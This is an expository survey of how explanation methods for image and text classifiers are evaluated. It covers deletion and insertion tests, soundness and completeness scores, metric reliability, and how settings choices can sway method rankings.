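Regions that follow real objects are easier for people to understand than tiles, and they often score better. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) replaced LIME's usual superpixels with segments from Segment Anything, a model trained on many images to outline any kind of object. They compared this version, DSEG-LIME, with versions that used four conventional segmentation algorithms, on 100 ImageNet photographs. They adjusted the algorithms to produce similar numbers of segments, and each explanation highlighted at most three segments.

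The ranges in this table cover four variants of LIME. The deletion column shows how often removing the highlighted segments changed the prediction, and the retention column shows how often those segments alone preserved it:

| Segmentation | Deletion ↑ | Retention ↑ | Share of image highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 72–74% | 73–77% | 17–18% |
| SLIC | 39–40% | 74–75% | 15% |
| Quickshift | 33–35% | 64–68% | 12% |
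| Felzenszwalb | 43% | 71–74% | 12–13% |
| Watershed | 44% | 77–79% | 12–13% |

DSEG-LIME did much better on deletion, but watershed, a conventional algorithm, did slightly better on retention. A plausible reason is that Segment Anything tends to put a whole object in one segment. Deleting that segment removes the entire object, while deleting three conventional superpixels may leave enough of it for the model to recognise. For retention, part of the object is often enough, so keeping the whole object helps little.

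DSEG-LIME also highlighted an extra 2 to 6 per cent of the image. This probably doesn't explain its lead of about 30 points on deletion, but the comparison would be stronger with equal areas. Using the same number of segments doesn't make them the same size. On a separate test that removed segments one at a time, where lower is better, DSEG with standard LIME scored 1.12, worse than SLIC's 0.81, although the other three variants of DSEG scored between 0.44 and 0.50.

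This approach suits photographs of objects, but other images need different units. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) applied LIME to images of documents. Using boxes around the text as units gave an insertion score of 0.764 and a deletion score of 0.031. A 4 × 4 grid scored 0.589 and 0.389, and Quickshift superpixels scored only 0.080 on insertion. The grid probably did poorly on deletion because each cell combines useful text with empty paper. Superpixels follow colour and texture, so they tend to break text into irregular fragments. But LIME produced a new explanation for each set of units, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the units on the test.

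#### Blocks and organs in CT scans

One study shows how the choice of units can inflate a score. Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, explained a model that outlines the lymph nodes and spleen in CT scans. They divided the volume around a chosen part of the outline into whole organs, regular blocks, or blocks split along the borders between organs. They then removed the units in order of importance by setting them to the density of air.

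One version of the test measured how far the model's new outline departed from its original one. Another measured the effect on areas that the model had wrongly included, known as false positives. These are the AOPC scores, where higher is better:

| Units | Outline | Outline, rescaled | False positives, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole organs | 0.202 | 0.775 | 0.709 |
| Regular blocks | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.525 |
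| Blocks split by organ | 0.258 | 0.900 | 0.817 |

The regular blocks have an almost perfect score for the outline. As Brioso and colleagues point out, this is largely because some blocks contain the target itself. Removing the lymph node prevents the model from outlining it, but does not show which surrounding anatomy the model relied on. The blocks also cover more of the volume, because the organ-based units leave out everything outside the labelled organs. For these reasons, Brioso and colleagues call comparisons between the three kinds of unit "not entirely fair".

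Rescaling each curve between the intact scan and the scan with every unit removed narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The raw and rescaled scores together suggest that removing every organ reduced agreement with the original outline by only about a quarter, whereas removing every block eliminated it. The rescaled score of 0.775 for organs therefore reflects the ranking of much smaller effects. For false positives, the blocks split by organ ranked first and the regular blocks last, so even the rescaled ranking depends on the question being asked. All of these results are preliminary because there were only eight test scans.

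### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of explanation methods should rank and delete the same units for every method, even if the methods computed their maps with different units. Using one method's superpixels would favour that method. Square tiles are the simplest choice because a value for each tile can be computed from any map, and because tiles of equal size rank the same by mean or by sum. Objects or organs are also suitable if the experimenter defines them before running any of the explanations, as in benchmarks built from object parts.

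The deleted area should also be equal at each point of comparison. If the units differ in size, deleting the same number of them does not ensure this, so the horizontal axis should count pixels. The random control has to use the same kind of unit, because deleting scattered pixels would add speckle to only one side of the comparison.

No single tile size suits evidence of every size, so testing several sizes is more informative than testing one. An image of 224 × 224 pixels divides into 784 tiles that are 8 pixels wide, 196 that are 16, 49 that are 32 or 16 that are 56. Deleting the tiles one at a time at all four sizes takes about 1,050 model runs per map, and testing retention as well doubles that. If one method leads at every size, the choice of tile size can't explain its lead. If the ranking of the methods changes with tile size, the separate results show the scale at which each map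 is useful, which an average would hide. A Grad-CAM map may identify the right part of a photograph at 56 pixels and add nothing at 8, because its cells are larger than the 8-pixel tiles.

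## High scores for explanations that do not explain

A region can pass a deletion or retention test without being the reason for the prediction, even if the experimenter chose the fill and tile size carefully. Passing is weak evidence if another region of the same photograph would pass the same test for a wrong answer. A region may also score well only because an algorithm tried thousands of candidates and kept the best.

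### Masks that support a wrong answer

Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, showed that a saliency map can score well for a label to which the classifier gives almost no probability. They used small photographs from CIFAR-10. For a photograph of a bird, the classifier gave "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" at most 0.00001. They searched this photograph for pixels that would make the classifier output "bird" with the rest hidden, and separately for pixels that would make it output "frog". The area under the insertion curve was about 0.90 for "bird" with the bird map and about 0.71 for "frog" with the frog map. The effect was weaker for a photograph of a ship, where a map for "cat" reached only 0.18.

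Gupta and colleagues borrow terms from logic to describe the problem. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it cannot prove a false one. Here the statement is "the model assigns this image to class $a$", the model's probability $f(x,a)$ is its degree of truth, and the map is the proof. Ordinary retention tests check completeness but not soundness.

Let $g$ be the area under the insertion curve for class $a$, using a grey fill and the map for that class. The two scores are:

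$$\alpha = \min\left\{\frac{\max(g, \epsilon_1)}{f(x,a)},\, 1\right\}, \qquad \beta = \min\left\{\frac{\max(f(x,a), \epsilon_2)}{g},\, 1\right\}$$

Completeness, $\alpha$, is low when the map supports the class less strongly than the whole image does, and soundness, $\beta$, is low when the map supports it more strongly. The constants, 0.01 and 0.001 in the experiments, limit the influence of classes with negligible probabilities. With these values, the frog map would have a soundness of about 0.001. An explanation method has to supply a map for every class, and each image receives the score of its lowest-scoring class.

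In one ImageNet photograph, the model gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. Three ways of making maps gave these results:

| Maps | Area for "desk" | Area for "desktop computer" | Worst completeness | Worst soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth masks | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Less smooth masks | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.44 |
| An earlier method | 0.43 | about 0.08 | 0.58 | 1 |

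The less smooth masks look best if only completeness counts, but they also more than double the model's support for "desktop computer".

That may not be a fault, since hiding a desk should raise the probability a model gives to the computer standing on it. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a dog and a cat 0.90 for "dog" and 0.05 for "cat". A faithful map for "cat" highlights the cat, but if its insertion area is 0.60, its soundness is only 0.05 / 0.60, or about 0.08. Low soundness therefore clearly indicates a problem only when the image contains no real evidence for the other class, as with the frog. Gupta and colleagues restrict their definitions to models that assign one label per image, but the images given to such models often contain several objects.

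#### Smoothness and soundness

Gupta and colleagues make their own maps by searching for a small mask that keeps the probability of a class high when pixels from a random training image replace everything outside the mask. They can add two constraints. The first is a total-variation penalty, which discourages specks by penalizing differences between neighbouring mask values. The second is to compute the mask at a quarter of the width and height and then enlarge it, which has a similar effect. Researchers had mostly defended these constraints by arguing that they made masks look more natural.

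These are results for 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Maps | Completeness ↑ | Soundness ↑ |
|---|---|---|
| Both constraints | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Penalty at a tenth of its strength | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Mask at full resolution | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| An earlier method that trains a network to draw masks | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| A blob in the centre of the image | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random values | 0.38 | 0.69 |

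The constraints lower completeness by 2 or 3 points but raise soundness by about 20 points or more, which is a better reason to use them than appearance.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a random map seldom gives strong evidence for any class. The earlier method in the table got its 0.84 by computing a map for the top class and reusing it for every other class, which Gupta and colleagues call "cheating". When they did the same with their own maps, soundness rose sharply and completeness did not fall. To address this, they separately check completeness for classes the model did not predict but gave a probability of at least 0.01. Methods that reuse one map do badly on this check.

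The usual metrics did poorly in the same experiment. The central blob, which uses neither the model nor the image, tied with the fully constrained maps on insertion, at 0.74. Random maps beat the fully constrained maps on deletion, by 0.45 to 0.50.

### Soundness as a property of features

"Soundness" has another meaning in Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*. Their measures compare the features that a map marks, $A$, with the features that the model really uses, $I$. If $\eta_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$ and $\varphi_i$ is the predictive information it holds for the model, then:

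$$\text{soundness} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A \cap I} \eta_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \eta_i}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A \cap I} \varphi_i}{\sum_{i \in I} \varphi_i}$$

Soundness is the share of the attribution that falls on features the model uses. Completeness is the share of the model's evidence that the map covers. Suppose a model recognises a husky from its head and body, and the head holds three quarters of the information:

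| Map | Head | Body | Wall | Sky | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Narrow | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

The broad map is complete because it covers everything the model uses, but unsound because half its attribution is on the wall and the sky. If the highlighted region included everything with a positive value, it would be the whole photograph, and the map would pass both the deletion and retention tests.

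In practice nobody knows $I$ or $\varphi$, so Li and colleagues estimate them from the model's accuracy. They assume that the less accurate the model is on a set of features, the less predictive information the set contains. To measure soundness, they restore each image's pixels in batches, in order of attribution. If a batch raises accuracy by less than a small threshold, they treat its pixels as non-predictive.

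This procedure should catch maps padded with irrelevant background, but it can misjudge evidence that works only in combination. If every photograph were like the bicycle that needs both wheels, restoring one wheel would add nothing to accuracy, so that wheel would count as useless and a correct map would get a lower score. The procedure also can't detect artefacts, because any pixels that raise the model's accuracy count as predictive, whatever the reason.

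### How a search finds artefacts

A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels that a mask can keep or hide, and a network may respond slightly to nearly all of them. A search over masks can exploit this by selecting many pixels whose tiny effects happen to change the network's output in the same direction.

Suppose a linear classifier adds up the contributions of 10,000 pixels and labels the image "husky" if the total is positive and "wolf" if it is negative. In one photograph, 6,000 pixels contribute +0.01 each and 4,000 contribute −0.01 each. The total is +20, so the label is "husky". A mask that keeps only the 4,000 negative pixels gives a total of −40, which is a "wolf" score twice as large as the full photograph's "husky" score.

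The search has much less freedom if it must keep a run of 900 neighbouring pixels. If positive and negative pixels are mixed at random, a typical run has about 540 positive and 360 negative pixels, totalling +1.8. The standard deviation between runs is only about 0.3, so almost no run would support "wolf". Gupta and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear classifiers. The required run length grows with the inverse square of the classifier's margin, so a classifier with a smaller margin needs much longer runs.

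The proof assumes that the pixels are in random order. In a real photograph, the evidence for "wolf" may all be in one place, such as a patch of snow, and a solid mask can select it easily.

#### Maps that need no search

Some metrics are so weak that a map can score well without any search. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, the near-uniform Fake-CAM beat every real method on Average Drop on all six networks, scoring at most 0.38 per cent while the others scored at least 5 per cent. The paper states that Fake-CAM also beat them on Average Increase, but its results contradict this for two networks. On ResNet-101, for example, Score-CAM scored 47.93 per cent and Fake-CAM 43.98 per cent.

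Deletion gave Fake-CAM a poor score on every network. On VGG-16, its deletion area was 32.87 per cent, while no real method was above 12. Insertion was less reliable. Fake-CAM came last on five networks, but on VGG-16 it scored 35.70 per cent, well above Grad-CAM's 19.56 and close to Grad-CAM++'s 36.60. Nearly all of Fake-CAM's pixels have the same value, so the sorting software presumably determined the order in which they were reinserted.

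#### Hiding the bird first

Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, tried to find out how high a perturbation score could go. They deleted superpixels from least to most important, so a larger area under the curve was better. They built the order greedily to maximise this area, rather than taking it from an explanation. On 1,000 photographs, the greedy orders averaged 87.8 or 91.1 per cent, depending on the type of superpixel, while the best ordinary explanation method reached 76.9 per cent.

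In one photograph of a bird, the greedy search hid the bird first, and the network still recognised it from the outline of the hole. An order that ranked the bird as least important therefore got an excellent score on this metric. Boubekki and colleagues call the strategy "counterintuitive yet valid" and doubt the metric because of it. In the two other photographs they show, the search hid the main object last.

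The order scores well partly because of how the deleted pixels were filled. Boubekki and colleagues replaced them with the mean colour, so the shape of the hole retained evidence that deletion should have removed. A fill that blends into the surroundings, like the one in ROAD, would probably have erased the outline and lowered the score.

### Explanation methods built on the metrics

Some recent methods deliberately optimise deletion and insertion scores. *Learn to Rank* presents AHA, which trains a separate network to produce attribution maps for a frozen classifier. The training minimises the area under the deletion curve minus the area under the insertion curve.

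Both scores depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. A small change in the map usually leaves the ranking unchanged, so the score stays the same and provides no gradient for training. AHA therefore uses a soft ranking during training, in which each region belongs partly to several ranks. The fill can then cover a region partially, and the score changes smoothly with the values in the map.

The paper acknowledges that a network trained this way on single pixels could learn to exploit fine patterns that the classifier is vulnerable to. As a precaution, AHA ranks square regions during training, varies the grid from 7 × 7 to 28 × 28, shifts it at random and penalises isolated peaks in the map.

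These are results for the class predicted by a ViT-B/16 classifier, averaged over black, mean-colour and blurred fills:

| Method | Deletion ↓ | Insertion ↑ | Average Drop ↓ | Increase in Confidence ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% | 36.8% |
| AHA, tuned for three steps on each test image | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5% | 42.3% |
| TIS, which removes sets of patches | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% | 45.6% |
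| MDA, which optimises the patch order for each image | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7% | 13.3% |

Tuned AHA leads on the two scores it optimises, while TIS leads on the other two, Average Drop and Increase in Confidence. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence of overfitting here because bright maps score better on both of the scores TIS leads. On the related ViT-B/32 classifier, tuned AHA also had the best Average Drop.

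*Learn to Rank* reports that AHA keeps its advantage on ROAD and when explanations are compared with object outlines. The outline comparison is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. AHA's explainer is built on DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision network, so the sharp edges in its explanations may partly come from what DINOv3 has learned about objects.

#### Searching for the region itself

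Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, search directly for a region of fixed size. Their program, TRACE, divides the image into regions, typically 64 superpixels, and works in rounds:

1. It samples many masks, each of which keeps the same number of regions.
2. It runs the model on each masked image and records the score of the chosen answer.
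3. It picks out the masks with the highest scores.
4. It samples the regions in those masks more often in the next round.

TRACE can also use the best mask as the start of a full ranking, which a greedy search then completes. On correctly classified photographs, this raised ResNet-101's insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848 compared with greedy search alone, but worsened its deletion score from 0.130 to 0.142. The same happened with another network, CLIP RN101. TRACE optimised only retention in these experiments, so some of its insertion gain came from sacrificing performance on deletion. Both scores improved slightly when two vision-language models answered questions about photographs, so improving one doesn't always worsen the other.

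Gu and colleagues also used TRACE to correct wrong answers on RePOPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present in a photograph. They searched for a single region that, shown alone, would make the model answer correctly. This worked in 255 of 270 cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B (94.44 per cent) and 288 of 300 for LLaVA-v1.5-7B (96 per cent).

They present this as a useful repair, but it also bears on soundness. In nearly every case, part of the photograph supported the opposite of the answer the model gave for the whole photograph. Some masks may have removed a misleading background, which would make the kept region genuine evidence. Others may just have hidden enough of the picture to change a "yes" to a "no". One control would be to search for masks that turn correct answers into wrong ones. If those searches succeeded just as often, we could infer little from a successful repair about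 what the region contained. The search also requires knowing the right answer in advance.

### Is it wrong to optimise the metric?

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, defend optimising explanations for the metrics. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, they argue, a program could search directly for the explanation that scores best, instead of generating one with LIME and then scoring it. On this view, other explanation methods are less effective ways of finding that explanation.

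Their program uses beam search to order the words of a sentence, aiming to maximize average comprehensiveness minus the average sufficiency gap. On film-review sentences, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency gap of 0.020, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME, and ran slightly faster.

The obvious objection is Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. Zhou and Shah checked for this in several ways:

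- **Other metrics.** The search needed to remove the fewest words to change the model's decision (25.2 per cent, against 28.1 for LIME). It did worse than LIME at matching the effects of removing single words, with a rank correlation of 0.438 against 0.527.
- **Noise in the ranking.** If the search had found fragile tricks, small changes to the order should have ruined its scores. They fell slightly faster than those of other methods but stayed competitive.
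- **Planted words.** Zhou and Shah scrambled the labels and inserted words that revealed the new ones, so the model had to use those words. When they inserted a sentence into one class only, the search put 92 per cent of the planted words at the top, against 84 for LIME. When they instead replaced common words throughout the text of one class, it found 54 per cent, against 62 for the explanation method SHAP.

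These results are good evidence that the search mostly found real influences on the model. They may not carry over to pixel masks, because the sentences averaged only 19 words, which allow far fewer accidental combinations than 50,176 pixels. A search over a few dozen superpixels is more similar to the search over words.

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) argue against these metrics by changing the model while keeping the explanation the same. They trained a detector to tell whether a text was intact, contained only the highlighted words, or had those words removed. Intact texts still went to the original model. For the other texts, the modified model assigned the original answer full confidence if only the highlighted words were present and zero confidence if they had been removed.

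On film reviews, the trick raised the comprehensiveness of attention-weight explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for intact texts. It raised the score for randomly chosen words from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than the 0.38 that the best real method scored without the trick.

For an intact review, the same original model still produces the answer and the explanation highlights the same words, so the explanation of that answer can't have become more faithful. This is true even if the altered program counts as a different model, so that objection doesn't justify giving it a different faithfulness score on these reviews. Comprehensiveness therefore can't be the definition of faithfulness for ordinary inputs. It is a proxy, so a method that optimises it also needs testing on something it did not optimise.

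### How much the defences help

Smoothness limits are effective against masks made of scattered specks, as the gains in soundness show. They would not have stopped the greedy order from hiding the bird, because that order already used solid superpixels. They also penalise faithful maps if the model relies on fine detail.

Testing with a different fill can expose maps that exploit the colour or edges of the original one. In an encouraging example from Gupta and colleagues, masks score 0.84 on completeness under a grey fill if the search replaced hidden pixels with other photographs, but only 0.64 if the search used grey. Optimising against photographs, the harder fill, evidently produced masks that still worked under grey. But a new fill is a valid test only if the method has never trained on it, and averaging over several fills can hide a failure on one of them. A texture that pushes the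 network towards a class in any surroundings would pass with every fill.

A second metric helps most when its weaknesses differ from those of the first. Deletion gives Fake-CAM a poor score because Fake-CAM doesn't rank the pixels usefully. Domeniconi and colleagues found that ROAD and their own combined metric, ARCC, gave low scores to Fake-CAM, HalfCAM and random maps. Those maps are crude, so the result doesn't show that a search optimising for ARCC would fail to find an uninformative map that scores well. ROAD is only a partly independent check on AHA, because it uses a different fill for removed pixels but compares the same two removal orders that AHA trains on.

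Training a model on masked inputs doesn't solve the problem either. EVAL-X, a test for text explanations, uses a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts, to score the words an explanation selects. Hsia and colleagues still reached optimal scores by choosing words that acted as a code for the answer. For example, the explanation could be a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one.

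Tests that use planted evidence are harder to exploit, because the correct answer comes from outside the model. But a method can still be designed around the kind of evidence it expects. Li and colleagues added square watermarks that revealed the class to one set of photographs and horizontal stripes to another. They wrote one explanation method that favoured squares and another that favoured whole rows. Each did well on the set it was made for and badly on the other. The method that favoured squares ranked first on ROAD for the watermarked photographs but last for the unaltered ones.

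## Whether the metrics give stable and correct rankings

A deletion or retention score can be unreliable, giving inconsistent results, or it can be reliable but not valid, like a bathroom scale that always adds five kilograms. A metric can't be valid without being reliable. Reliability is easier to test because it only requires comparing scores with each other, while testing validity requires knowing what the model relied on.

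### Agreement between images

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. If several psychologists assess the same people, their assessments should largely agree. Tomsett and colleagues treat each image as one of the psychologists. A metric scores several explanation methods on one image, which produces a ranking of the methods, and other images should produce similar rankings. This property is called inter-rater reliability, and Krippendorff's alpha measures it:

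$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. With many images and no ties, alpha is almost exactly the average rank correlation between two images' rankings.

The experiment used a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with all 10,000 test images. The metrics ranked four explanation methods and an edge detector, which ignores the network. These are the alphas for three metrics, with the two perturbation curves stopped after 100 of the 1,024 pixels:

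| Metric | Mean colour, edge detector included | Mean colour, edge detector excluded | Random colours, edge detector excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most important first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least important first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with single-pixel deletions | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Researchers often regard an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value for any version of any metric was 0.48. Even that value was partly due to the edge detector, which ranked low on most images.

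Given these numbers, the best-scoring method on one image is a poor predictor of the best-scoring method on the next. But low agreement doesn't prove that the metric is at fault. If Grad-CAM explained large objects better and gradients explained small ones better, even a perfect metric would rank the two methods differently from image to image. Repeating the random-colour deletions on the same image would help to separate the two causes, because any change in the ranking could only come from the metric.

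Averages are much more stable. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychometrics, estimates how well the average ranking from $n$ images would correlate with the average from another $n$ images of the same kind:

$$r_n = \frac{n\alpha}{1 + (n-1)\alpha}$$

Ten images are enough for a correlation of 0.90 when alpha is 0.48, and a hundred images give 0.94 when alpha is 0.13. This fits Tomsett and colleagues' observation that scores varied widely between images while the margins of error around the averages were very narrow. They warn that average scores are a poor guide to future images, which is right for any one image but too strong for the average over a large new set.

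Other metrics have done better on the same test. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) uses 2 × 2 mosaics of four photographs, two of them from the target class. Its main score is the share of a map's positive values that falls on those two photographs. For ResNet50, alpha was 0.71 on mosaics drawn from all of ImageNet and 0.88 on an easy set of cats and sports cars. For the smaller network VGG11, alpha stayed below 0.6. A metric's reliability therefore depends on the model and the images. It also depends on which methods are compared, since a method that is obviously better or worse than the others raises agreement.

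A highly reliable metric may not be valid. Fresz and colleagues point out that a map marking a single pixel in the right photograph would get a perfect score without giving the user any useful information. A metric that only measured a map's brightness could also have an alpha close to 1.

### Disagreement between metrics

Even when average scores are stable, they can rank explanation methods differently depending on which pixels are deleted first. When Tomsett and colleagues deleted the most important pixels first, SHAP and gradient times input did best. Deleting the least important first put the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition at the top and gradient times input last.

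They suggest two reasons. Edge detectors give low values to large plain areas, and painting a plain area in the mean colour removes little information, so the network's score stays high. SHAP and gradient times input also produce negative values, for pixels that supposedly count against the class, and the test deletes those pixels first. The network was already more than 99 per cent confident on 59 per cent of the images, so its confidence could hardly rise on those. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was at most 80 per cent, these two methods did better than random deletion.

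Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, studied eight explanation methods on ImageNet. For each method, they checked whether the photographs with good insertion scores also had good deletion scores. With both scores oriented so that higher was better, the rank correlations for ResNet50 ranged from −0.64 to −0.72. They concluded that insertion and deletion reflect opposite ideas of a good explanation.

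Differences between the photographs may account for much of this. If a network can recognise an object from a fragment, its score rises early during insertion, which counts in the map's favour, and stays high during deletion, which counts against it. Suppose an easy photograph has an insertion area of 0.80 and a deletion area of 0.30, and a hard one has 0.50 and 0.10. The easy photograph's map scores better on insertion and the hard one's scores better on deletion, even if both maps rank the evidence perfectly. Comparing different maps of the same photograph would avoid this problem.

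Their comparison of methods is better evidence of a conflict. Coarse maps, such as those from RISE and Grad-CAM, did better on insertion and Average Drop, while sparse gradient maps did better on deletion. To find out whether sparsity was responsible, Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the maps of two gradient methods:

| Map | Average Drop ↓ | Increase in Confidence ↑ | ROAD ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 96.85% | 1.81% | 0.292 |
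| Integrated Gradients, blurred | 44.99% | 21.88% | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad | 96.99% | 1.67% | 0.447 |
| SmoothGrad, blurred | 49.11% | 15.12% | 0.185 |

Blurring also improved the insertion scores and made the deletion scores slightly worse. On ROAD, it moved SmoothGrad from last of the eight methods to third. As in Song and colleagues' experiment, the blur used no information about the network, so much of the difference in scores comes from the texture of the maps. Average Drop favours bright maps, so sparse maps also score worse because they are dark. When Vandersmissen and Oramas instead kept the top half of the pixels at full strength, Average Drop agreed weakly with insertion for all eight methods. Before that change, it had disagreed for three of them.

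They were more optimistic about the settings within a single metric. Correlations among four versions of insertion, which used different fills and either pixels or small regions, ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. Those among four versions of deletion ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. They inferred that such choices have only a limited effect on rankings. But easy photographs tend to score high under every version, which would also raise these correlations, and two closely matched methods can still swap ranks when the correlation is high.

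### Choosing settings to get a result

*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) showed how easily a researcher could exploit the freedom to choose settings. It listed common settings for the deletion curve: three sizes of deletion step, three fills (two kinds of noise and a blur), and the choice of whether to normalise the map. These make 18 combinations, any of which would look normal in a paper.

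On MNIST digits, changing the fill from uniform noise to blurring changed which method had the best (lowest) score. With noise, plain gradients scored best, at 20.23 against 25.19 for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). With blurring, LRP scored best, at 19.31 against 22.96 for plain gradients.

They then searched the combinations for the one that most favoured a chosen method over its rivals. These are the results for small chest X-rays that a network had to classify as pneumonia or normal:

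| Settings | LRP | Plain gradients | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common choice | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour gradients | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

Any of the three methods could rank first, although KernelSHAP and plain gradients were close in the last two rows. The other datasets left less room to change the ranking. On ImageNet, plain gradients ranked first under the common settings and all three manipulated ones, though their lead over KernelSHAP could shrink to 0.45 points, with scores of about 74.

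A researcher can carry out a small version of the same search without meaning to cheat, by trying a few settings and keeping the one that "works". Tuning the settings separately for each method has an even larger effect. It cut LRP's score on MNIST from 25.20 to 7.86, so a researcher who tuned only their own method could report a large but meaningless lead.

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every combination in an agreed set and averaging the ranks. For method $m$ among $M$ methods, with settings $a$ from a set $A$, the Mean Resilience Rank is:

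$$\mathrm{MRR}_m = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \frac{\mathrm{rank}_m(a)}{M}$$

The method with the lowest score gets rank 0, so a low average rank is best for a deletion curve. Over all four datasets, the average rank was 0.29 for LRP, 0.31 for KernelSHAP and 0.41 for plain gradients. The 0.02 gap between LRP and KernelSHAP is much smaller than the spread of 0.31 in KernelSHAP's ranks. The ImageNet figures are also hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, because plain gradients had the worst average rank on ImageNet but ranked first in all four settings reported individually.

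Averaging makes it much harder to pick a convenient setting, but it requires testing every method on every combination of settings, and the ranks change if someone adds another method. Someone also has to decide which settings to include. If most of them favour sparse maps, the average will too. The full table of ranks would at least let readers see which conclusions depend on which settings.

### Different metrics, different claims

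Metrics can still disagree without noise, an awkward fill or an unusual image. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves this for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity. It calls two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, in at least one case, the first ranks explanation A above B and the second ranks B above A.

The counterexample has an input with four parts, which could be four patches of a photograph. The model's score depends on which parts are present:

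| Parts present | Score |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |

Suppose one explanation highlights parts 2 and 3, and another highlights parts 3 and 4. Keeping only parts 2 and 3 leaves a score of 7, so the sufficiency gap is 13. Keeping only parts 3 and 4 leaves a score of 6, so the gap is 14, and the first explanation is better by sufficiency. Deleting parts 2 and 3 leaves parts 1 and 4, with a score of 5, so comprehensiveness is 15. Deleting parts 3 and 4 leaves parts 1 and 2, with a score of 1, so comprehensiveness is 19, and the second explanation is better by comprehensiveness.

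Infidelity tests the values in a map rather than a highlighted region. It is the average squared difference between the change in score that the map predicts and the change that occurs. In this example, the experimenter removes one part at a time, and the score falls by 12, 3, 2 and 1 for parts 1 to 4. Three maps then give these results:

| Values for parts 1 to 4 | Top two parts | Infidelity ↓ | Sufficiency gap ↓ | Comprehensiveness ↑ |
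|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each map ranks first on one metric. The map that perfectly predicts every single deletion ranks last on the other two, because parts 1 and 2 add almost nothing to the model's score by themselves. The model behaves reasonably, in that adding a part never lowers its score.

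The paper's explanation is that a map or region can be interpreted as different claims. Highlighting a dog's head could mean that the prediction depends on the head, or that the head is enough for the prediction. A number on the head could be a forecast of what happens if someone removes it. Each metric tests one of these claims. On this view, "faithfulness" means that the claim is accurate, but the intended use has to determine which claim is being made.

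Its main example is the notice in which American lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A procedure based on Shapley values, which average each factor's effect over every order of adding the factors, assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use. A notice with two reasons would therefore name the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. This is a reason not to split the effect if the notice is meant to help people find errors in their records.

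The same reasoning applies to images. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on snow can test this with deletion. Showing a reviewer the smallest crop that still produces the diagnosis requires retention.

Other researchers see the disagreement between metrics as a much more serious problem. The paper quotes Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who conclude that some of these metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Tomsett and colleagues treat low correlations between metrics as a warning sign, because the metrics are all supposed to measure the same thing.

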